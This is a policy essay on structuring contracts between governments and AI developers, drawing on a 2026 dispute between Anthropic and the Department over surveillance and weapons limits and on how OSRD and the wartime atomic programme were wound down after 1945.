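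Lawfulness is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, however. Officials often decide in secret what the law allows, and a court may not review their decision for years, if ever. Congress also wrote many surveillance rules when analysts could read only a small part of what they collected. Even when a lawyer has approved a mission, the model used for it may still often mistake farmers for soldiers.

One argument that developers must be able to refuse unsafe uses is that they understand their models. Amodei told the department that his proposals came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". This is a good argument for the limit on weapons, because others can test whether current models are too unreliable, and Anthropic would have to abandon the limit if a later model proved reliable enough.

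The argument is weaker for surveillance. Anthropic can explain what its models make possible, but it has no special authority to decide how much the state should know about its citizens. Congress should decide that. Until it does, Anthropic can still decline to take part, as du Pont could have declined to build Hanford. Hegseth blurred the difference between declining to supply a product and controlling it after delivery when he spoke of a veto.

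A developer's refusal matters much less when several companies can do the work, because the government loses only some time and perhaps some quality. Hegseth said he had many others to choose from. If only one developer had a model that the country urgently needed, its refusal would come close to a veto, and the government would have a better case for compulsion. Congress should then state whether the government's emergency powers cover use restrictions, so that neither side has to guess.

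Until then, the fairest rule is to let developers refuse uses before they sign and let the government buy elsewhere. Lawfare similarly argues that the government can drop a supplier under ordinary procurement law and does not need extraordinary powers. The government went well beyond choosing a different product when it told contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. In court, Justice Department lawyers took a much narrower position, saying the directives did not stop military contractors from using Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

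### Terms for settling the next dispute

A contract can deal with disagreements over use in several ways, and each would have helped with a different part of the 2026 dispute.

| Remedy | What it could have done in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written use limits | Defined the forbidden surveillance and weapons before deployment | Useless if nobody can detect a breach |
| Amendment procedure | Replaced a three-day deadline with a fixed period for talks | Either side can stall |
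| Neutral decision-maker | Tested whether Claude was reliable enough for weapons | Cannot decide what surveillance should be legal |
| Orderly exit | Moved the department to another supplier without punishing Anthropic | May cost the government its best tool |

The terms "mass surveillance" and "lethal autonomous warfare" are too vague to enforce without more detail. A contract should specify, for example, whether officials may use a model to search location data bought from a broker for a million Americans, and whether a system that shoots down incoming missiles counts as autonomous. Since the developer may not be able to see classified use, an auditor with a security clearance should check a sample of the usage logs and report any breach to both sides.

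An amendment procedure should let either party propose new terms, allow perhaps 60 days for talks and keep the old terms in force until they end. It also needs an emergency exception, because an officer under attack has no time to ask a company for permission. The contract could let a named senior official override a limit for 72 hours to protect lives, as long as the official tells the auditor within a day. The developer would have no role in the operation, but the auditor, who is outside it, would know how often officials used the exception.

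A neutral body should test claims about reliability. Suppose both sides agree to allow a weapon if the model wrongly decides to fire in fewer than one in 1,000 cases. If the testers run 3,000 independent and realistic scenarios and see no such decision, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below that limit. The result would apply only to that version of the model and to battlefield conditions similar to those tested.

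Disputes about what the contract means need a judge or arbitrator. The standard disputes clause in federal contracts generally requires a contractor to keep working until the dispute is settled. That works for disputes over money, but it would force a developer to support a use it thought dangerous. The contract should suspend only the disputed use until the ruling and let all other work continue.

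Employees need their own way to object, because their company may have agreed to a use that they oppose. Franck rightly asked for access to a policymaker before joining, but he did not secure a deadline or a meeting with the person who would decide. A contract could require the sponsor to deliver a signed objection, unopened, to the deciding official within 48 hours. The official would have to confirm reading it before going ahead, except in an emergency. The official could still reject the objection, but no intermediary could hold it until after the decision, as Groves did with Szilard's petition.

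If none of this produces agreement, either side should be able to end the contract on the same terms. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months after he had called it a risk, and the company had already offered to help with a transition. Six months is a reasonable transition period to write into a contract. The old use limits should apply throughout that period, and the government should not bar the company from unrelated work because it refused new terms.

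## Ending the partnership and moving to peacetime rules

A contract that lets either side leave over a disagreement also needs terms for a planned ending, when the government no longer needs the work. After 1945, Bush closed OSRD and handed off its remaining work, while the atomic programme's plants kept running under new management.

### Why Bush wanted to close OSRD

Bush sent Roosevelt a plan for closing OSRD in August 1944, a year before Japan surrendered. In June 1945 President Truman asked that OSRD continue until Congress had created a permanent agency for military research. Bush objected four days later, in a letter quoted in the National Academies' history. He thought war agencies should not continue into peacetime, and that had been his understanding with Roosevelt and the congressional appropriations committees. Most of his senior scientists were unpaid volunteers who had joined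 for the war.

His most important reason was that some readings of the old conflict-of-interest laws would practically have prevented an agency that awarded contracts from using volunteers. OSRD depended on people whose own universities and companies held its contracts, which the country had tolerated in an emergency. To continue in peacetime, the agency would have had to replace those people or get a lasting exemption from the ordinary rules.

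Bush was open to permanent agencies. He wanted a new foundation to support research, including military research, and in June 1946 he agreed to chair a board that coordinated research for the Army and Navy. Some suspected him of trying to keep his wartime authority, though he later wrote that he had been anxious to leave government.

### Where the contracts went

OSRD was fairly easy to close because its contracts were short and many could run out. The agency's spending fell from $167.5 million in the year ending June 1945 to $17.9 million in the next. The armed services took over work they still wanted, and the War Department produced a 62-page pamphlet on the transfers, *Take-over of OSRD contracts* (1945). The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, which had developed the proximity fuze, continued under a Navy contract.

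In mid-1946 Time reported that OSRD had quietly closed and that the military was now funding university research. The Army and Navy were prepared to spend $135–175 million a year on research, compared with about $30 million for all American universities before the war. The comparison exaggerates the change, because only part of the military money was for universities. Many scientists were alarmed nonetheless. The Office of Naval Research, which Congress created that August, eased some of their fears by letting researchers choose their own problems in basic science, publish their findings and go on teaching.

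OSRD still existed on paper until *Terminating the Office of Scientific Research and Development* (Truman, 1947) abolished it at the end of 31 December 1947. Although Bush had kept the civilian agency outside the armed services, the order gave its remaining staff, property, contracts and records to the National Military Establishment, the forerunner of the Defense Department.

OSRD's medical contracts were handled differently. Rolla Dyer, director of the National Institute of Health, sat on OSRD's medical committee and suggested that his institute take over its contracts, according to Hektoen International (2022). A law of July 1944 had already allowed the Public Health Service, the institute's parent body, to make research grants to universities and hospitals. On 1 January 1946 Bush transferred 42 medical contracts to the service and 23 to the Army. But Ernest Allen, who helped set up the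 institute's grants office, wrote in *Early Years of NIH Research Grants* (1980) that the institute accepted 66 projects. That is close to the combined total of 65, so he may have been remembering that figure.

The institute turned the contracts into grants. Cassius Van Slyke, who ran the office, thought researchers should not have to send the quarterly financial and scientific reports that contracts required. Many of the projects used a lot of penicillin, and its price fell sharply just as the institute received them, leaving money to spare. The office invited medical school deans to apply for the surplus by letter and received a great many requests. Panels of outside scientists judged the requests, a system that Gross and Sampat trace to OSRD's medical committee. Grants grew from just over $4 million in 1947 to more than $100 million ten years later.

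The change to grants gave scientists more freedom but removed a regular report to the sponsor. If an AI developer's contract became a grant, the developer's duty to report dangerous test results could disappear along with the routine paperwork. That duty should be in a separate agreement that continues whatever form the funding takes.

### The board that was supposed to fill the gap

The services had tried to avoid a gap after OSRD. In September 1944 a committee of officers and civilians recommended a permanent Research Board for National Security. Because Congress might act slowly, the committee also proposed a temporary version within the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government. The board would have 20 officers and 20 civilians and would direct research through contracts.

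Frank Jewett, president of the Academy, wanted to keep the board there. He argued that nobody yet knew what a permanent agency should look like, and that one created in haste would be "devilishly hard to modify or eliminate". Most of the Navy's representatives disagreed. They feared that a future secretary could dissolve or underfund a board that depended on the services for money. One admiral warned that the supposedly temporary board would become permanent anyway.

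Harold Smith, the government's budget director, made a more basic objection to Roosevelt, that a board under the Academy "would not be responsible to any part of the Government" although it would direct research on weapons. On 31 March 1945 Roosevelt barred the armed services from funding the board. Smith's staff later suggested making its members unpaid federal officials, but Jewett refused because they would then be subject to conflict-of-interest laws and the Academy might lose its independence.

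Truman kept Roosevelt's policy, and in October the services revived the board as a purely advisory body. In December the Comptroller General, the government's chief auditor, ruled that military officers could not sit on it. Without officers, the board would have had no influence over the services, and they closed it in March 1946.

Smith was right about accountability. The board had proposed a first programme worth $17 million, and the Academy's president would have appointed the people spending it. The same objection would apply to giving a public AI research budget to an association of developers and academics. But rejecting the board did not lead to a better civilian body in time, because Congress and Truman argued over a science foundation until 1950. By then other agencies had taken most of the work.

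### Settling accounts and releasing reports

Ending a weapons order was more complicated than letting a research contract expire, because a factory might have half-finished goods, unpaid suppliers and government-owned machines. The U.S. Congress's *To provide for the settlement of claims arising from terminated war contracts* (1944), usually called the Contract Settlement Act, set rules for this more than a year before the war ended.

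Suppose the government cancelled an order and the manufacturer claimed $80,000. The two sides would first try to agree on a sum. Because the amount was over $50,000, a review board of at least three people would check any agreement, and the agreement stood if the board did nothing for 30 days. If the talks failed, the manufacturer could demand a written decision within 90 days. The government then had 30 days to pay at least 90 per cent of the amount it had decided it owed, less any advances, and the manufacturer could appeal or sue for more. The government also had to remove its machines within 60 days of a request, unless other terms applied.

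An agreed settlement was final, with exceptions for fraud, excess profits and a few other matters. The General Accounting Office, which audited for Congress, could check only whether the payment matched the settlement and whether there were signs of fraud. It could not reopen a settlement on the grounds that the price seemed too high, though it could report to Congress on an agency's methods.

The Army also persuaded some contractors to agree on cancellation terms while they were still working, as if their contracts had already ended. It tested the idea on about 15 companies, according to Time's *Transition Turn on the Heat*. By 31 March 1946 the government had settled all but 23,900 of 177,000 main contracts, Time's *Government Box Score* reported. The rest were probably among the hardest to settle, since their original value averaged about $1 million. Du Pont did not receive its one-dollar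 fee for Hanford until 1950 because the government took so long to terminate the contract, according to Time.

Quick and final payment is worth copying, since a developer waiting for its money has a reason to keep a project going. But in an AI contract, the final settlement should close the developer's claim for its costs without ending its duty to keep test logs or to warn people about faults it discovers later. Sixty days is also a short time to empty a computer room, and whoever removes the machines could easily erase the logs on them.

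The government was slower to release what it had learned. *Executive Order 9568* (Truman Library), issued in June 1945, let the director of war mobilization review secret research the government had paid for. A Publication Board, made up mostly of civilian cabinet members, advised him on what to release. The director could recommend releasing a report even if the agency that had classified it objected, but the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy made the final decision. The President could also exclude a whole subject by declaring it a "closed field".

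Libraries began receiving OSRD's reports in 1946, according to CRL's *OSRD reports*, and an index published in June 1947 lists only those declassified by then. The Library of Congress received 35,000 to 40,000 paper copies in 1960, when the collection was declassified. Its guide, *The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) Collection*, says some have never been catalogued.

The sponsor of an AI project should pay for an index of hazards before the staff leave, while somebody still remembers what the file names mean. Without one, an engineer may not know that an old accident report exists. Harvard's radar-jamming laboratory did something similar for its records, with an archive office of up to eight staff.

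### The atomic programme carries on

Nobody could close the atomic programme as Bush had closed OSRD, because someone had to look after its reactors, radioactive waste and bomb material regardless of what Congress decided. The Army ran the programme under wartime arrangements for 16 months after Japan's formal surrender.

Bush, Conant and Stewart had helped draft an early plan for a permanent commission. A similar bill, introduced in October 1945, proposed nine part-time commissioners who would choose a full-time administrator, and it allowed military officers to hold any of these posts. Nearly 3,000 scientists and technicians from the wartime laboratories joined a federation that campaigned against the bill. They disliked the bill's harsh secrecy penalties and feared military control. Senator Brien McMahon's rival bill proposed a commission of five full-time civilians appointed by the President.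 The Senate added a military liaison committee to McMahon's bill and passed it unanimously in June 1946, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* also called for Congress to be "currently informed" about the programme, a large change from the secret briefings of 1944. But the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission did not take over until midnight on 31 December. By then the Army had already made one of the most important decisions about Hanford's future management, replacing du Pont with General Electric as the plant's operator in September.

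The handover changed the leadership much more than the work. The Atomic Energy Commission (1947) reported that the Manhattan District had more than 5,000 employees and its contractors more than 50,000. The transfer order, reprinted by PocketLaw, gave the commission the contracts, patents, equipment and records. Its general manager came from OSRD, and all nine members of its main scientific advisory committee had worked for OSRD or on the bomb. This continuity made a dangerous handover easier, but it left few leaders who had not helped build what they were now supposed to control.

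The Atomic Energy Commission was both a promoter and a regulator. It made material for bombs and paid for nuclear research, and the 1946 act also gave it the power to license uses of atomic energy (notes in the U.S. Code, 2009). These roles conflicted more after 1954, when Congress rewrote the law and allowed private companies to build reactors. The commission then had to encourage the nuclear industry while deciding whether its plants were safe. An act of October 1974 abolished the commission, moving regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and weapons production to a separate agency.

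So the double role lasted 28 years. Some of the harm appeared in the first year, when officials were already withholding radiation records to avoid lawsuits. Hanford's iodine releases continued under the commission, although the plant eventually stored its fuel for much longer before dissolving it. As a permanent owner, the commission at least had the chance to correct a dangerous practice.

### What the wartime money left behind

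Closing an agency does not reverse its effects. In *America, Jump-started*, Gross and Sampat (2020) studied how OSRD's research changed American invention over the next 25 years. They collected records of the 2,254 contracts they could identify, held by 461 contractors, and of the resulting inventions. Using these and other sources, including Manhattan Project records, they found 3,137 patented inventions and matched them to the full record of American patents.

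They divided the country into clusters, each one a county and a field of technology, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the home of MIT. For each cluster they calculated what share of the patents filed between 1941 and 1948 came from OSRD research. They then tested whether this share predicted the number of patents in each year from 1930 to 1970. In simplified form, their equation is:

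ln(patents) = βₜ × ln(OSRD share) + cluster effect + year effect + error

The cluster effect removes lasting differences between places, and the year effect removes national rises and falls. βₜ then measures how strongly the wartime share is linked to patenting in year t, compared with the start of the period. If OSRD had chosen places that were already growing faster, βₜ would have been rising before the war.

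Until 1940, patenting followed similar trends in clusters (such as electronics in one county) where OSRD went on to fund a large share of patents and in those where it funded a small share. Clusters with large shares jumped ahead during the war, fell back briefly and then grew for decades. If OSRD funded twice the share of patents in one cluster as in another, such as 10 per cent rather than 5, the first typically gained about 20 per cent on the second by 1960 and 30 per cent by 1970. The most heavily funded quarter of clusters produced roughly 40 to 60 per cent more patents than clusters with no OSRD patents (the paper gives different figures in different places).

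Gross and Sampat checked whether later government funding explained this, since many wartime centres also benefited from Cold War spending. The effect was about the same whether later federal funding was high or low. It also did not come mainly from OSRD's own contractors or from patents that built directly on OSRD inventions. New firms started in the funded clusters and existing firms moved in, which suggests that the war created concentrations of skilled people that then attracted more.

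The gains came entirely from counties that were already among the top 5 per cent for patents in the 1930s, and clusters with little OSRD funding declined after the war. Some of the growth may therefore have been activity that moved between places, and the study cannot show how much the country gained overall. OSRD also did not choose its contractors at random. The matching trends before 1940 make it less likely that the choice of places explains the result, but do not rule it out.

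The study counts patents, firms and jobs, so it does not measure whether the work behind them was safe. Its findings still matter for oversight. If much of the growth after an AI partnership happens at companies that never signed its contracts, the safety terms in those contracts will not bind them, and only general law will apply. The same process could also improve safety if a few years of public money for testing AI models left behind firms and researchers who continued the work after the funding ended.

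### Whether temporary agencies are safer

The case for temporary agencies is that they cannot keep inventing reasons to exist, and OSRD's history supports this fairly well. OSRD closed, most of its leaders returned to their universities and companies, and nobody had to persuade a large civilian bureaucracy to give up its wartime freedoms.

OSRD could close cleanly partly because it had transferred its most dangerous project, the atomic programme, to the Army in 1943. Other organisations wanted most of the research that remained. The atomic programme would have been dangerous to abandon, so its longer life does not show that permanence made it less safe. It and OSRD differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of an end date.

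Closing OSRD also left no one responsible for some obligations. By the time Congress helped the family of Carl Sanborn, the Caltech rocket worker, OSRD no longer existed. Workers whose illnesses developed slowly could need help decades later, so a permanent agency with good records would have protected them better than a temporary one.

Temporary bodies can also survive under other names. The office that settled war contracts closed in December 1946, but its duties passed to the Treasury and then to the General Services Administration, according to the National Archives' *Records of the Office of Contract Settlement*. Its advisory board became a board of contract appeals that was still operating in 1979. Their survival was harmless, and probably useful, but a secret AI programme could outlive its original purpose in the same way.

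Authority to develop or promote a dangerous technology should expire unless someone renews it, but the duty to oversee its safety should continue until someone shows that the hazard has gone.

### Closing an AI partnership

Since no surrender will end the rivalry with China, the contract needs an end date. Three years would allow time for serious work. The project should then stop unless Congress, with the hazard memorandum and the reviewers' latest objections in hand, votes to renew it. Refusing to fund a program can end it as effectively as repealing a law. ibiblio's *The War Agencies of the Executive Branch of the Federal Government* records that the wartime Committee on Physical Fitness ended in June 1945 because it received no further appropriation.

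Renewal votes can become routine, especially once a project employs people in many districts. A developer also has little reason to worry about a vote if it can continue the same work with private money, since the end date would stop only the government's part. Stopping the developer's part would require a law.

The contract should settle at signing who gets what, because the parties will have less reason to cooperate later.

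| What remains | What happened after the war | What an AI contract could require |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | OSRD's work went to other agencies; the commission took over the bomb | The developer keeps models it paid for; a custodian keeps one sealed copy of models the project paid for |
| Equipment | The government removed its machines from private factories and kept the atomic plants | Public computers go to a safety laboratory once the logs have been copied |
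| Staff | Many scientists went home; most atomic workers stayed with the plants | Staff may leave, but keep their right to report hazards |
| Safety records | OSRD's went to the military and the Army's to the commission | An archive that will not have to pay claims |

Model weights are the hardest item. Deleting every copy would prevent theft, but investigators might later need the exact model to find out why it caused harm. A reasonable compromise is to have a custodian with no use for the model keep one encrypted copy offline. Versions with their safeguards removed for testing are especially dangerous, so the custodian should keep those only if an incident is still under investigation. The government would have to delete its other copies. If the developer cannot see into classified systems, as Anthropic could not, an auditor with a security clearance would need to confirm the deletion.

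Emergency exemptions need their own expiry dates, since the wartime indemnity power and patent secrecy both outlived the war. An AI contract could list every rule it sets aside, such as limits on hiring people with company ties or on buying without competition, and explain why each exemption is needed. All the exemptions would end with the project. If the project were renewed, each would need separate approval again, because a project that still needs experts may no longer need to let them hold shares in a contractor.

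Finally, Congress should choose the regulator before the partnership ends, and should not choose the agency that sponsored the work. The Energy Department would be a poor choice while it runs the Genesis Mission with AI companies' money. The Commerce Department has the testing centre but also promotes American exports, so the centre would need independence from the officials who promote them. The new regulator should start work at least a year before the end date, with access to the models and the people who built them. It could then object to a change of operator or a plan for the model weights while the developer still had contract payments to lose.
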